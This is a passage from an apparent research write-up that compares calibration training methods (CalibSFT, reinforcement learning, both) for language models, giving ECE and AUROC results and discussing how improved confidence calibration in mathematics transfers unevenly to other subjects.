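| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
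| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination was better than reinforcement learning alone on all four measures, and this also held for the other four methods. Accuracy rose on average over the five methods, by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. Reinforcement learning alone also improved AUROC on these benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues saw no such rise during training.

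The improvement transferred unevenly to other subjects. ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.182, but AUROC rose only from 0.657 to 0.713, and CalibSFT alone lowered it. A model that has learned to state lower confidence on mathematics will probably sound less overconfident about history too, but its stated confidence won't necessarily be much better at distinguishing its correct history answers from its wrong ones.
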